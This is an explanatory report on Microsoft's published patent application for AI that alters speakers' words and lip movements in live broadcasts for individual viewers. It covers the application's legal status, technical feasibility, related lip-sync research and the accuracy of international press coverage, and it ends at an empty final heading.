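# Reaction to Microsoft's patent application for altering speech in live broadcasts

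## What Microsoft filed and where the application stands

On 29 October 2026 the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) published Microsoft's application for a patent on software that edits live video of people speaking. The software would replace some of a speaker's words within seconds, redraw the speaker's lips to match, and tailor the changes to each viewer. The patent has not been granted, and Microsoft has announced no product based on the application.

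News outlets in several countries reported the application in November, and four concerns recurred in their coverage: censorship, privacy, the authenticity of live video, and the loss of a broadcast that is the same for everyone. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's AI Patent Could Put Words in Your Mouth Mid-Sentence* (2026) lists privacy, censorship and trust first. Daniel Sims, in TechSpot's *Microsoft patent filing describes AI that rewrites what people say in livestreams*, worried that viewers could watch edited streams without realising it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Microsoft Patents an AI That Can Literally Put Words in People's Mouths*, wrote that viewers could follow a live event without hearing anything they didn't want to hear.

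A deepfake is video or sound altered or made with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Much of what Microsoft's software would produce fits that definition, though a clip that only loses an "um" barely does. Lip synchronisation means redrawing a speaker's mouth to match different words. Existing models for it keep the frame count and timing of the original video, so an editor cannot easily insert or remove speech. *EditYourself* (2026), a research paper on editing videos of talking people, sets out to overcome this limit. Microsoft wants to remove words as well as swap them, so its system would need more than this kind of lip synchronisation. The viewer profile, which Microsoft calls a "profile of a user", is the stored information about a viewer, such as age, languages and location, that the system would use to decide which words to change.

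### The record

The application first drew attention through *Microsoft Files Patent to Rewrite What Speakers Say in Live Video* (2026), a page on Patentlyze, a website that tracks large technology companies' patent filings. The page went up on 30 October, the day after the application was published, and is the source for most of the details below.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Publication number | US 2026/0341309 A1 |
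| Application number | 19/193,093 |
| Title (abbreviations simplified) | Near Real-Time AI Enhancement of Video or Augmented Reality Presentations of Live Events |
| Applicant | Microsoft Technology Licensing, LLC |
| Inventors | David Callaghan and Dinesh Kumar |
| Filing date | 29 April 2025 |
| Publication date | 29 October 2026 |
| Contents | 20 claims, 11 drawings |
| Examination | Claims rejected as filed, 29 July 2026 |

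The USPTO application number comes from *Microsoft files patent for AI that can rewrite what people say* (Mark, 2026), a post on an investment blog. "Near real-time" in the application's title means a delay of roughly 1 to 10 seconds between the event and what the viewer sees. Augmented reality adds digital images to a person's view of their surroundings, for instance through glasses.

IPqwery's *Microsoft Corporation*, a page in a database of patents and trademarks, lists 64,278 records for Microsoft and its subsidiaries. Of these, 54,706 belong to Microsoft Technology Licensing, the subsidiary that holds most of the company's patents. The page counts 218 new records in July 2026, 169 in August and 189 in September. These figures mix patents with trademarks and US records with foreign ones, so they indicate the scale of Microsoft's filings but not the number of new US applications. New Microsoft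 records appear in patent databases every day, and this application became news because of its subject.

Microsoft's application has been published but not granted. The code "A1" at the end of its publication number marks a published application. If the USPTO grants a patent on it, the patent will get a new number ending in "B2". *Systems and methods for reconstructing video data using contextually-aware multi-modal generation* (Biswas and Tahiliani, 2025), a Verizon patent on AI that fills in missing video when a signal drops, went through both stages. Verizon filed the application on 24 March 2023, and the USPTO published it as an A1 document on 26 September 2024 and issued the B2 patent on 19 August 2025, almost 29 months after filing.

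The full text is available on a legal information website as Justia's *Near Real-Time Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enhancement of Video or Augmented Reality (AR)* (2026). The page title describes the application as "issued October 29, 2026", which readers can easily take to mean that the patent has been granted. Patent lawyers normally use "issued" only for granted patents, but here it means only that the application was published that day.

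### What the claims ask for

A patent gives its holder the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, in return for describing the invention publicly. A patent application is a request for that right, and the USPTO usually publishes the application before deciding whether to grant the patent.

The claims in a patent application are numbered sentences that define what the applicant wants to own. A claim can be independent, meaning it stands alone, or dependent, meaning it refers to another claim and adds a detail that makes it narrower than that claim. Twenty claims is common for a US application because the USPTO charges extra for each additional one.

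Claim 1 of Microsoft's application, an independent claim, covers an AI agent that picks out words in live speech and a generative AI system that replaces them in the audio and video, with smooth transitions on either side. Another independent claim covers translation for viewers whose profile does not include the speaker's language. Patentlyze also highlights a dependent claim under which the system keeps the unedited original as a "ground truth" recording. A competitor's system that kept no original would fall outside that claim but could still be covered by the broader claim that the dependent one refers to.

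In the application's abstract, the AI agent chooses words according to a set of parameters "and/or" a profile of the user, but claim 1 requires both. A product infringes a claim only if it has every element of the claim, so a system that applied one fixed list of banned words to everybody, with no profile, would appear to fall outside claim 1 as Microsoft wrote it. Tailoring to the viewer is therefore part of what Microsoft is trying to patent, which is relevant to several of the concerns in the press.

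The rest of the document is the description, which can cover much more than the claims. Callaghan and Kumar begin by complaining that existing recording methods aim at an "exact copy" of a talk, so filler words and colloquial terms stay in unless skilled technicians remove them with specialised tools. They then describe two solutions, the live system and a method for finished recordings. In the second, software would change the script or transcript first and then alter the sound and picture to match.

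Readers of the press coverage need to distinguish the application's description from its claims. The application's summary carries a standard disclaimer that Microsoft does not intend it to identify the essential features of the claimed invention or to help determine the scope of the claims. A use that appears in the description may not appear in any claim, so it is good evidence of what the inventors had in mind but not of what Microsoft would own.

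Neither part of the document is evidence that the system exists. US patent applicants do not normally have to provide a working model. They have to describe the invention well enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use it, which they can do without building it. Companies also have reasons to file on ideas they may never sell, since a patent can bring in licence fees or keep a rival out of a market. Even an application that fails can, once published, stop a later applicant from patenting the same idea. When Harrison Dupré asked Microsoft about the application, the company did not immediately respond.

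Sims at TechSpot grants that patents do not always become products, but notes that Microsoft, Sony and other companies filed several in the past year on using generative AI to alter content in real time, and takes the frequency as a sign of strong interest. Patentlyze counts this as the sixth Microsoft filing on its watchlist for AI photo editing. Sims's reading seems about right, since Microsoft is spending money to secure rights in this area, but nothing public yet ties the effort to a product or a date.

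### Why the application appeared in October 2026

Microsoft's application was published on a schedule set by law. Since the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999, the USPTO has had to publish most patent applications promptly after 18 months from the earliest filing date on which the applicant relies. BlueIron's *When are patent applications published by the USPTO?*, an intellectual-property firm's guide based on the office's examination manual, quotes the rule from 35 U.S.C. 122(b). An applicant can ask for earlier publication or, under certain conditions, ask the office not to publish. The office also does not publish applications that are no longer pending or that fall under a secrecy order.

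Microsoft filed the application on 29 April 2025, and the USPTO published it exactly 18 months later, on 29 October 2026. The USPTO publishes applications every Thursday, and 29 October was a Thursday, so the usual lag of a few days didn't occur. (Verizon's application came out 18 months and two days after filing.) The timing also suggests that Microsoft neither asked for early publication nor relied on an older application, since either would normally have brought the date forward.

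The timing of the application's publication followed from a filing made a year and a half earlier. Microsoft didn't choose it as a company chooses when to announce a product, so it doesn't show what Microsoft was planning in the autumn of 2026. The text that reporters read in November reflected Microsoft's thinking as of April 2025.

### The examiner's rejection

A patent examiner rejected the application's claims on 29 July 2026, 15 months after filing and three months before publication. Patentlyze calls the rejection routine and says amendments usually follow.

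The US patent office (USPTO) takes a similar view. Its *Responding to Office Actions* defines an "office action" as a letter from the examiner that requires a signed written response before the examination can continue. The response must address every ground of rejection and every objection. In a leaflet for inventors without a lawyer, the USPTO says they may still have "a good idea you can patent" after a rejection. It explains that the examiner does not consider the application ready for approval yet, and suggests that applicants consider amending it.

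Examiners most often reject claims because an earlier document already describes the same invention, or because the invention would have been obvious to a specialist who knew the earlier work. Applicants tend to start with broad claims and narrow them later, so a first rejection is weak evidence of whether a patent will eventually follow. Examiners assess whether an invention is new, non-obvious and properly described, not how it might affect public debate or a viewer's privacy, so a rejection is not an official judgment against the technology.

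Microsoft has at most six months to reply by statute, according to the USPTO, but examiners set a shorter period in practically all cases. The usual period for this kind of rejection is three months, which the applicant can extend by paying a fee. Filewrapper's *Public Service Announcement* (2022), a law firm's notice about trademark deadlines, compares the new trademark timetable of three months, with a possible three-month extension, to the one already used for patents.

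The USPTO can lengthen a patent's life to make up for its own delays. Under a rule that BlueIron quotes, any time beyond three months that an applicant takes to answer a rejection counts against that extension, in addition to the fee for a slow reply.

Counting from 29 July, the three months ended on 29 October 2026, coincidentally the day of publication, and the six months end on 29 January 2027. If Microsoft sends no adequate reply by its final deadline, the application is legally abandoned. On 22 November, Mark still described the rejection as the latest step and wrote that Microsoft could respond. No report since then has mentioned a reply or a further decision by the examiner. This is weak evidence that Microsoft has not replied, because news outlets seldom report every letter in a patent file.

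If Microsoft does reply, it can argue that the examiner was wrong, narrow the claims, or do both. The examiner may then allow the claims or reject them again. Even after a "final" rejection, Microsoft could appeal or pay for another round of examination. The final claims may therefore differ from the 20 that the USPTO published. Microsoft might, for example, have to move a detail from a dependent claim into an independent one to distinguish its invention from the earlier ones the examiner has found. In that case the patent would cover less than the press described in November.

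A granted patent would normally last until April 2045, twenty years from the filing date. It would let Microsoft stop other companies from selling the claimed system in the United States, or charge them for a licence. It would not oblige Microsoft to build the system, or exempt the system from laws on privacy, broadcasting or impersonation. If the USPTO refuses the application for good, Microsoft and its competitors could still build the software, provided that they did not infringe anyone else's patent.

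## How the system would replace words and redraw lips

Claim 1 describes a series of operations on a live recording, each of which works on the output of the one before. If the AI agent misidentified a word at the start, the viewer would hear the wrong word in the speaker's voice and see the speaker's lips redrawn to match it.

### Finding the words

The system captures live video and audio of people speaking as two matched streams, which the software has to hold in memory while it works on them. *Microsoft patent patently offensive audio* (2008), a news report on an earlier Microsoft patent, describes how broadcasters already delay live programmes by a few seconds so that a reviewer can catch swearing. The new application would use the same delay for much more processing. Capture can fail when two people talk at once, applause covers a word, or the speaker lifts a microphone in front of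 their mouth.

The AI agent then scans the speech. In practice it needs instructions and a transcript with a start and end time for every word. The instructions come from the parameters and the viewer profile, both of which claim 1 requires. A parameter might be a rule to remove filler words, and the profile might show that the viewer is not American and may not know American slang. The agent then produces a list of words to change and the times at which they occur.

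Some of these words are much easier to find than others. The categories that Harrison Dupré quotes from the application include "um" and "ah", stutters, colloquial terms such as "y'all" and "bite the bullet", offensive words, and misused or misspoken words. "Um" has a recognisable sound and almost no meaning, so software can find it by its sound. "Bite the bullet" consists of ordinary words, and a historian of battlefield surgery may mean it literally. To catch a misspoken word, the agent has to know what the speaker meant to say. A minister who says "million" where the audience expected "billion" may have misspoken or may be announcing a smaller programme, and the agent can't tell which from the sound alone.

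Speech recognition software gives each candidate word a probability, so the agent also needs a cutoff for when to change a word. Microsoft's earlier patent, as The Escapist reported, included an adjustable "probability threshold" for this purpose. Lowering the threshold catches more target words but also changes more innocent words that resemble them. Someone speaking 150 words a minute says 9,000 in an hour, so an agent that wrongly flagged one word in a thousand would make nine mistaken edits. A reader of live captions often spots such mistakes because the sentence looks odd, but the later steps in Microsoft's process would remove many of these clues.

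### Choosing a replacement

The system replaces the marked word with new text, or with a gap if the word should be removed. It bases this choice on the word, the sentence around it and the viewer's settings. Patentlyze reports that the replacement can come from an internet search and that the application proposes instant fact-checking as a use. A search might help with a term the speaker has coined, but its timing is hard to plan for because it depends on a network. The quality of the results also depends on other people's web pages.

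A replacement has to fit the sentence's grammar as well as its meaning. If the system changes "y'all" to "everyone" in "I hope y'all enjoy the show", it also has to change "enjoy" to "enjoys". The new words must fit the time available too.

### Making new sound and new frames

The generative AI system replaces the chosen words in both the audio and the video. For the audio, it needs the new text and enough of the speaker's voice to imitate, and it generates a short clip of that voice saying the new words. A synthetic word can be clear and still sound wrong, for instance if it is calm in the middle of a shouted sentence or lacks the echo of the hall. Microsoft's 2008 patent already described modifying speech in the speaker's own voice, so the newer part of the proposal is changing the video.

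The system combines the original frames with the new sound to draw new frames in which the mouth matches it. The sounds "p", "b" and "m" require closed lips, so an open mouth on a "b" reveals the edit. The jaw and cheeks have to move too.

The software also reworks the audio and video just before and after the replacement. A speaker's lips start to shape the next sound before the current one has ended, so a cut exactly between two words would make the mouth jump. To avoid this, the software blends the replacement with a little of the original speech on either side, which also alters the edges of words the speaker really said. The join is most likely to show when something besides the mouth is moving, such as a hand crossing the face, or when background music skips a beat.

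### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Microsoft. A speaker says, "I hope, um, y'all enjoy the show." The viewer's settings remove filler words and replace regional expressions, so the viewer should hear, "I hope all of you enjoy the show." The video runs at 30 frames a second with a four-second delay, so the system holds 120 frames at any moment.

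"Um" lasts 0.4 seconds, or 12 frames, and "y'all" lasts 0.3 seconds, or 9 frames, so the system has 21 frames to fill. "All of you" takes 0.6 seconds, or 18 frames, and a barely noticeable pause can fill the other 3. Blending takes 6 more frames on each side. In all, the system redraws 33 frames, or 1.1 seconds of video.

The time limit starts when the camera captures the first of those 33 frames, since that frame is due on the viewer's screen four seconds later.

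| Step | Time (seconds) | Running total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until the speaker has finished "um, y'all" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Listen to a little more speech for context | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Recognise the words | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Select the words and choose the replacement | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Make the new sound | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Draw 33 frames at 30 frames a second | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Put sound and picture back into the stream | 0.2 | 3.9 |

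This leaves a tenth of a second to spare. An internet search lasting half a second would make the edit late, and the system would have to play the original words or fall further behind. A better design could save about a second by showing the first redrawn frames while still drawing the last ones, if it could draw at least as fast as the video plays.

The system spends the first 1.4 seconds waiting for the speaker, and faster chips would not shorten that wait. The low end of Microsoft's 1-to-10-second range for the delay therefore seems too short for anything beyond a brief filler word. With a one-second delay, the system in the example would have a tenth of a second after the end of "y'all" to do everything else.

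In the example, the "um" made room for the longer phrase. If the speaker had said only, "I hope y'all enjoy the show," the system would have 9 frames for a phrase that needs 18. It could play the new phrase at double its natural pace, which would sound hurried. It could pick something shorter, such as "you", and lose the sense of addressing a whole group. Or it could insert 9 extra frames and let the rest of the speech run 0.3 seconds late.

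Inserting frames causes two further problems. The camera recorded nothing for the 9 added frames, so the software has to invent the whole image, including the speaker's hands and anything moving in the background. Ordinary lip synchronisation is not enough here because it keeps the original number of frames. The delay also accumulates. Twenty such replacements would add 6 seconds to the original 4 and push the broadcast to the limit of what Microsoft calls near-real-time. The system could catch up by cutting pauses, which Sims at TechSpot lists among the things it would remove, and each deleted "um" would recover 12 frames. A fluent speaker who uses a lot of slang would give the system the fewest chances to catch up.

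### Translation with matching lips

Under the second independent claim, which covers translation, the system would replace the foreign words with translated ones and redraw the video, including the lips, so that the speaker appears to be talking in the viewer's language. Sims compares this with YouTube, which already offers AI translation of the audio but doesn't change the speaker's mouth.

Selecting words is simpler for translation than under claim 1, because the agent only has to recognise the language. If a speaker mixes two languages and the viewer knows one of them, only part of the speech needs changing. Drawing is a far larger task, though. The earlier example involved 33 frames, whereas ten minutes of continuous speech at 30 frames a second comes to 18,000, and the speaker's mouth may need redrawing in nearly all of them. A system that draws slightly slower than the video plays can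 still handle occasional edits by catching up in the time between them, but in continuous translation it would fall behind with no chance to catch up.

Differences in word order also take up time. A German speaker can say, "Ich habe das Buch, das du mir gegeben hast, gelesen", which means "I read the book that you gave me". The German word for "read" comes last, but in English it comes second. If the German takes three seconds to say, a system with a four-second delay has about one second left for translating, speaking and drawing. It could start earlier by guessing the verb, as human interpreters sometimes do, but it could not take back a wrong guess once the viewer had seen and heard it.

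Translation also has advantages over the edits in claim 1. The system redraws the speaker's mouth continuously instead of repeatedly returning to the original picture mid-sentence, so there are fewer joins to hide. Viewers are also more likely to know that something has changed, at least if they know the speaker doesn't speak their language.

### Where the software would run

The application names AR glasses, phones, tablets and video cameras, and according to Patentlyze, the software could run on the chips inside them. A phone or tablet would receive the original broadcast and edit it for its user. A video camera would edit the speech before it was broadcast, so everyone who received its output would get the changed words unless the original was sent too.

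Running the software on the viewer's device avoids a round trip to a distant server, and the broadcaster doesn't have to produce a separate video for each viewer. But one device's processor and battery then have to support all the work in the table. A desktop computer or server has much more power available and is easier to cool.

AR glasses raise a separate problem if the viewer is in the same room as the speaker. The viewer sees the real face immediately through transparent lenses, so the glasses would have to cover it with a face that is four seconds behind the speaker's hands, and earphones would have to block the real voice. A patent held by Snap, the company behind Snapchat, describes eyewear that turns a person's speech into moving lips and displays them on a mask over that person's face, in near-real time and "with little latency". Such an overlay can only work with a very short delay.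 Microsoft's glasses make more sense for someone who uses them as a screen to watch a distant event, or who is willing to watch the whole scene on video a few seconds late.

### A shortened speech after the event

Callaghan and Kumar also propose generating a shortened version of a speech once it is over, using their transcript-first method for finished recordings.

This task is easier because the software can process the whole speech before selecting what matters, which no live system can do, and can redo a bad join as often as necessary. A person could also check the result before anyone else saw it. If the software shortened the speech only by removing sentences, the result would resemble an ordinary highlights video with the cuts hidden. If it wrote new sentences to summarise the old ones, the speaker would appear to say things they never said, and nearly every frame of their mouth would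 need redrawing.

### What already works

Most of the system's parts exist, and several run live. Translation is probably the furthest along. In conference slides from 2026, Microsoft lists an Interpreter agent and live translated captions for Teams, its meeting software, along with a public preview of consecutive interpretation, which translates after the speaker pauses. Google researchers reported in November 2025 that their model could translate speech aloud in the speaker's voice with a delay of about two seconds. Earlier systems that chained separate models for recognition, translation and speech had taken four to five seconds. Those delays fit within Microsoft's range, but they cover only the audio.

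Companies also sell tools for altering the video. Microsoft's *Breaking bottlenecks* (2025), a promotional post about a start-up called AKOOL, describes video translation, face swapping and "real-time customization" running on Microsoft's cloud. Because the post is advertising, it is better evidence that customers can buy these functions than of how well or how fast they work. Sims notes that real-time face swapping is already popular with scammers, so software can evidently alter a moving face during a live call well enough to fool some people.

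AI can also process broadcast video quickly. *Using AI to Improve Real-time Video Production* describes a test at Chilevisión, a Chilean television channel owned by Paramount, in which software raised the resolution of a live signal to 4K with a delay of under 600 milliseconds. Sharpening a picture is easier than generating a mouth movement, because the software already has an image of what it should show. Still, the test shows that an AI model can run in a working broadcast system and use only a small part of a four-second delay.

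In April 2024, Microsoft researchers presented VASA-1, a model that turns one photograph and an audio clip into a video of a person talking. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, an encoder first extracts the person's identity, three-dimensional appearance and facial dynamics from the photograph. A diffusion model, which builds its output from random noise in repeated steps, then generates the movements of the face and head. The researchers reported that VASA-1 could produce up to 40 frames a second at 512 by 512 pixels, with an initial delay of about 170 milliseconds, on a desktop computer with a single graphics card. Microsoft decided at the time not to release a demonstration or a product until it was certain that people would use the technology responsibly.

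More recent models can do this for much longer. The Decoder's *New AI model generates 45-minute lip-synced video from one photo* describes LPM 1.0, a 2026 model that runs in real time. It generates nods and shifts of gaze while its character listens, and lip movements and body language while the character speaks. It can take details such as teeth and profile views from reference material instead of generating them from scratch. This version does not accept video as a control input, but its project manager, Ailing Zeng, says the framework could support it later.

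That limitation matters for Microsoft's proposal because a system that edits live video has to produce one second of footage that matches the real footage before and after it, including the lighting and the position of the head. LPM 1.0 and VASA-1 create a complete performance, so viewers have no real footage from a moment earlier to compare it with. The edit is short, but in some respects it is harder than generating a whole performance.

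Researchers have mostly tackled that problem on recorded video. *Video Regenerate* (He, Bendel and Bailey, 2026) presents a model for the editing company Descript. When a user changes a word in the transcript, the model redraws the lower part of the speaker's face to match the new audio. It needs no separate training for each person because it takes the speaker's identity, teeth and lighting from a few frames of the same video. A live system would need the same ability, since it could not spend hours learning each new speaker's face.

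*FacEDiT* (2025), a research paper on editing videos of talking people, comes closest to what claim 1 describes. The model hides the facial movement to be changed, then fills the gap using the new speech and the movement on either side. The new stretch can be longer or shorter than the old one, which addresses fitting "all of you" into the space of "y'all". According to the paper, the edits preserve the person's identity and join smoothly with the surrounding movement. A live version would still have to wait for some of the movement after the edit, like the half second of context in the worked example.

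The paper also reports that *FacEDiT* struggles with extreme side views, mostly covered faces and fast head turns, a weakness it inherits from LivePortrait, the existing tool it uses to read facial movement and render the new picture. Visual jumps and stale backgrounds sometimes remain even when the predicted facial movement is plausible. The model also does not generate upper-body gestures from the speech, so a speaker's hands might emphasise a word that is no longer there. These failures would be rare for a lecturer in front of a fixed camera but common for singers, sports commentators and anyone who paces around a stage.

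No public demonstration has yet selected words for a particular viewer, changed the length of the speech and hidden the joins on live footage, all within ten seconds and without a person checking the result. The measured delays suggest that this is achievable. A company with Microsoft's resources could probably build a version in 2026 that ran on a powerful server and handled one well-lit speaker facing the camera. Reliably editing a crowded, fast-moving event on a pair of glasses would be much harder, and the published results don't yet show that it can be done.

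## How the story spread and how accurately it was reported

Patentlyze posted its page about the application at 3:04 a.m. US Eastern time on Friday 30 October, the night after the USPTO published the application. By late November the story had appeared in at least eight countries and five languages. Many of the writers worked from the Patentlyze page or from an article on the American technology site Futurism, and only a few show signs of having opened the application. As a result, several reports leave out the same information, and some repeat the same mistakes.

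### From Patentlyze to the foreign press

Patentlyze addressed its page to people who have sat through too many presentations full of "um". It presented the system mainly as a way to make talks cleaner and translate them quickly, and discussed the risks near the end, where it wrote, "The catch is trust".

Harrison Dupré's article for Futurism followed just after noon on Sunday 1 November and had a much more alarmed tone. Harrison Dupré credited Patentlyze, but also linked to the patent office's copy of the application and quoted phrases that Patentlyze hadn't, such as "coined terms". Harrison Dupré saw the application as a possible start for "filtering tools that subtly alter reality". The article exists in two versions with the same time stamp. Under the headline, one has a mild joke, "Talk about a new kind of filter", and the other has "There's simply no way something like this wouldn't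 get abused almost immediately." It is unclear which version came first.

Less than 14 hours later, the Chinese portal Sina carried a report by Huanqiu, the website of the *Global Times* newspaper. Sina's *直播不再真实？* (2026) ("Are livestreams no longer real?") takes its facts from Futurism. It reports that the technology has set off a debate in the industry and that outsiders fear new deepfakes and "information cocoons", the Chinese term for filter bubbles. It names no one from either group. Futurism's article had been online for half a day, so it may have made up most of the debate.

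The story reached Morocco on 4 November, when the newspaper *La Nouvelle Tribune* published an English-language article, *Microsoft's new AI patent could put words in your mouth. Literally* (El Khyat, 2026). El Khyat gave a local example, an English lecture that viewers would see and hear in French or Arabic. People have long treated video as strong proof of what someone said, and El Khyat's main concern was that this kind of editing would weaken that proof. El Khyat named no source for the article's account of the application.

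Two very different reports appeared on 5 November. One, from IBTimes UK, promised "chilling questions" in its summary. The paper first addressed readers as speakers whose words Microsoft's software might change, warning in its headline about words in "your mouth". In the line below, it addressed them as members of the audience, warning that different viewers might get different versions of the same speech.

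The Ukrainian coverage was calmer. InternetUA's *Microsoft запатентувала штучний інтелект, який зможе змінювати промову людей* (2026) credits ZN.ua, the website of a Kyiv weekly, and says the site Patentlyze noticed the application. Most of the article explains how the software would remove filler words and translate speech, and the last sentence warns about deepfakes. Finance.ua's *Microsoft запатентувала ШІ, який зможе змінювати промову людей безпосередньо під час трансляції* carries nearly the same text from the same weekly.

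In his TechSpot article of 7 November, Daniel Sims credits Patentlyze and worries in particular that the software would hide its edits and that scammers would use it. The related filings he cites are all about video games: a Microsoft filing from July on rewriting a game's code to suit the player, and several from Sony on predicting the next frame or button press. These filings show an interest in altering entertainment as people use it, but none involves changing what a real person said.

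The same day, the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 retold Futurism's article in a few short paragraphs. *Microsoft patent proposes AI tool to rewrite speech in live broadcasts* (2026) stresses convenience and opens by saying that viewers "could soon" filter out stutters, mispronunciations and regional slang, though nothing in the public record supports "soon".

Three more reports followed within three days. DoNews' *微软申请AI实时语音唇动同步修改专利* (2026), a one-paragraph item published in China on 9 November, carries a notice that an AI model generated it automatically. On 10 November an Israeli site ran Walla's *סוף האמון בשידורים חיים?* (2026), whose headline means "The end of trust in live broadcasts?" The page's browser-tab title soberly states that Microsoft is seeking a patent, while its title for promotional links translates as "Microsoft wants to change what you heard in a live broadcast".

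On 11 November, Benchmark.pl's *Microsoft chce opatentować AI do zmiany słów na żywo* (2026) cited the Polish Press Agency (PAP), the national news agency. Outlets across Poland use PAP's reports, so the story may well have run elsewhere in the country. According to Benchmark.pl's headline, the system will also correct factual errors. The headline presents this as a feature, whereas Patentlyze had mentioned fact-checking as one of the things that made trust a problem.

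Mark's investment blog post of 22 November came last and had the longest list of details. It links to the application's text on Justia and to two further reports by the technology sites TechPowerUp and Tbreak.

| Date | Report | Source it credits or links to | How the headline describes the patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October | Patentlyze | The application | "Files Patent" |
| 1 November | Harrison Dupré | Patentlyze, the application | "Patents" |
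| 2 November | Sina | Futurism | "AI patent" |
| 4 November | El Khyat | None | "New AI patent" |
| 5 November | IBTimes UK | None in headline or summary | "AI Patent" |
| 5 November | InternetUA | ZN.ua, Patentlyze | "Patented" |
| 7 November | TechSpot | Patentlyze | "Patent filing" |
| 7 November | bdnews24 | Futurism, Patentlyze | "Patent proposes" |
| 9 November | DoNews | None | "Applies for" a patent |
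| 10 November | Walla | None in headline or summary | No mention |
| 11 November | Benchmark.pl | PAP | "Wants to patent" |
| 22 November | Mark | The application, TechPowerUp, Tbreak | "Files patent" |

### Patents, patented, wants to patent

The Futurism and Ukrainian headlines are wrong, because to patent something is to obtain a patent on it. Harrison Dupré and InternetUA both correctly report in their first sentences that Microsoft applied for a patent. But someone who saw only the headline on social media would think Microsoft had obtained one, when an examiner had rejected the claims three months earlier.

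"Files patent" is common shorthand for filing an application, and few readers will be misled by it. "Microsoft's AI patent" is worse because it suggests that the patent has been granted. El Khyat used that wording in the headline but wrote one of the most careful articles, with the correct publication date and a clear warning that the application is "not an announced product". TechSpot's "patent filing" and Benchmark.pl's "wants to patent" were accurate and still short enough for a headline.

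Simpson (2008) correctly used "Gets" in the title *Microsoft Gets Patent for Patently Offensive Audio Content*, because the USPTO had granted Microsoft's earlier patent on censoring broadcast audio.

### Wrong dates and a mistranslated meeting

Harrison Dupré wrote that Microsoft had "just filed" the application, when the USPTO had just published it. Sina repeated the mistake, writing that Microsoft had applied "recently", and TechSpot called it a filing "from late last month". The error makes an 18-month-old application look like a recent decision by Microsoft.

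The Ukrainian reports gave the correct filing date but put publication on 30 October, a day late. The error probably came from Patentlyze's page, which shows near the top both the application's publication date, 29 October, and the date the page was last updated, 30 October. The mistake is minor, but it helps to show where the reports' text came from.

The same reports also contain a more serious mistranslation. Patentlyze suggested that people could use the software to follow "a live lecture, a concert or a meeting" in another language. InternetUA and Finance.ua listed concerts, "мітинги" and lectures. The word "мітинг" comes from the English "meeting" but means a public rally, usually a political one, so readers in a country at war could reasonably have concluded that Microsoft had political rallies in mind.

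Both Ukrainian reports also state that the changes "will be practically unnoticeable". Patentlyze had written that the system redraws the mouth so that the edit doesn't show, which describes the inventors' aim. Nobody has demonstrated the complete system, so nobody knows how noticeable its edits would be.

TechSpot and InternetUA also made a small error about languages. The translation claim depends on the languages in the viewer's profile, which can list several. TechSpot referred to the viewer's "native language", and InternetUA told readers that they would hear the speech in their native language. The difference affects multilingual viewers. Under the claim as Patentlyze describes it, a Ukrainian whose profile included English would hear an English speech unchanged.

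Sims's article has a more serious problem with attribution. Sims writes that "Microsoft says its latest patent is only for cleaning up and translating broadcasts". In a news report, "Microsoft says" normally means that the company has made a statement, and here it sounds like a reassurance to worried viewers. Sims cites no such statement and appears to be paraphrasing the application. The word "only" is also hard to defend, because two paragraphs later Sims reports that the system could censor profanity and replace words with the results of internet searches. Patent applicants usually try to keep their options open, and promising to use an invention for just two harmless purposes would limit them.

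Sims also uses "claim" to mean both a numbered claim and a whole application, which makes it hard to tell what Microsoft is trying to own. The article includes the viewer's age, location and native language in the first claim, but the part of claim 1 that Patentlyze quotes refers only to "a profile of a user".

Outlets described the "ground truth" recording in three different ways. Patentlyze reported that it appears in only one dependent claim, which makes it optional. Sims wrote that the translation system keeps the original but the word-replacement system doesn't. bdnews24 and Sina presented the saved original as Microsoft's answer to the risk of misuse. Patentlyze's account is the most precise, and bdnews24's would give readers far more confidence in the safeguard than the claims justify.

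### Who sets the profile

A less visible distortion began with Patentlyze, whose page says the AI would flag "words you would rather not hear, using a profile you set up". The quoted part of claim 1 doesn't specify who writes the profile or who chooses the AI agent's separate set of parameters. It might be the viewer, a broadcaster, an employer or Microsoft.

InternetUA repeated Patentlyze's version almost word for word, including a profile "set by the user" and words the user "would not want to hear". bdnews24 wrote of "personal preferences", and Sina described a broadcast rewritten to suit the individual viewer's tastes. Mark instead attributed the choice to the software, describing an AI that picks out words "it wants changed". The quoted claim supports neither account. Misreporting who chooses the changes matters more than getting a date wrong, because a filter that people choose for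 themselves raises different objections from one imposed on them.

### What most of the reports left out

Several omissions come from Patentlyze's page, which is short and focuses on the claims. Mark's post draws on the longer description and adds details missing from the page. A viewer's profile could include ethnicity, religion and education. The system could compare live speech with an existing script, or update what a speaker says to match "the latest understanding" of a subject. It could change the camera angle to draw attention away from the speaker. The software could also run in the cloud, whereas Patentlyze describes it as working "right on your own device".

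The proposal to generate a shortened speech after the event also received little attention, although it goes further than replacing "y'all". TechSpot, bdnews24, InternetUA, Sina and El Khyat left it out. They were covering a story about live video, and Patentlyze's summary gave them no reason to look further.

El Khyat's article is accurate about the law but misses the main point of the invention. It never mentions the viewer profile, which claim 1 requires. Its readers would have learned that software might change a speech, but not that their neighbours might hear a different version.

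Some reports shortened the list of target words as the story spread. Harrison Dupré quoted a long list that included "offensive words, insensitive words, or inappropriate words". bdnews24, working from that article, kept the filler words, stutters, mispronunciations and regional expressions but left out everything offensive. Finance.ua also lacks a mention of offensive words that appears in InternetUA's version of the same text. Readers of bdnews24 or Finance.ua would have had little reason to think about censorship. Sina kept the offensive words and strengthened the suggestion of censorship by describing them as "subjectively judged" offensive, a qualifier that isn't in the list Harrison Dupré quoted.

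Patentlyze, DoNews and Mark report the examiner's rejection, but TechSpot, bdnews24, El Khyat, Sina and the two Ukrainian reports don't mention it. The item that an AI model wrote therefore described the application's legal status more fully than most of the human reporters did. It may be wrong, though, that the examiner rejected only "some" of the claims, since Patentlyze reports a rejection of the claims as filed.

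### Microsoft's silence

Microsoft has made no known public comment on the application. Patentlyze posted its page early on Friday and Futurism published on Sunday, so Microsoft had at most two and a half days, mostly over a weekend, to answer Harrison Dupré's request for comment. Its failure to reply in that time is very weak evidence of what the company thinks.

A day later, Sina wrote that Microsoft had not commented publicly "so far", which is true but makes the silence sound longer than it was. TechSpot, bdnews24, El Khyat and InternetUA don't mention asking Microsoft anything. The company may have had little to gain from replying, because defending the idea would have made it look like a product plan and playing it down could have complicated a pending application.

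### How many reactions there were

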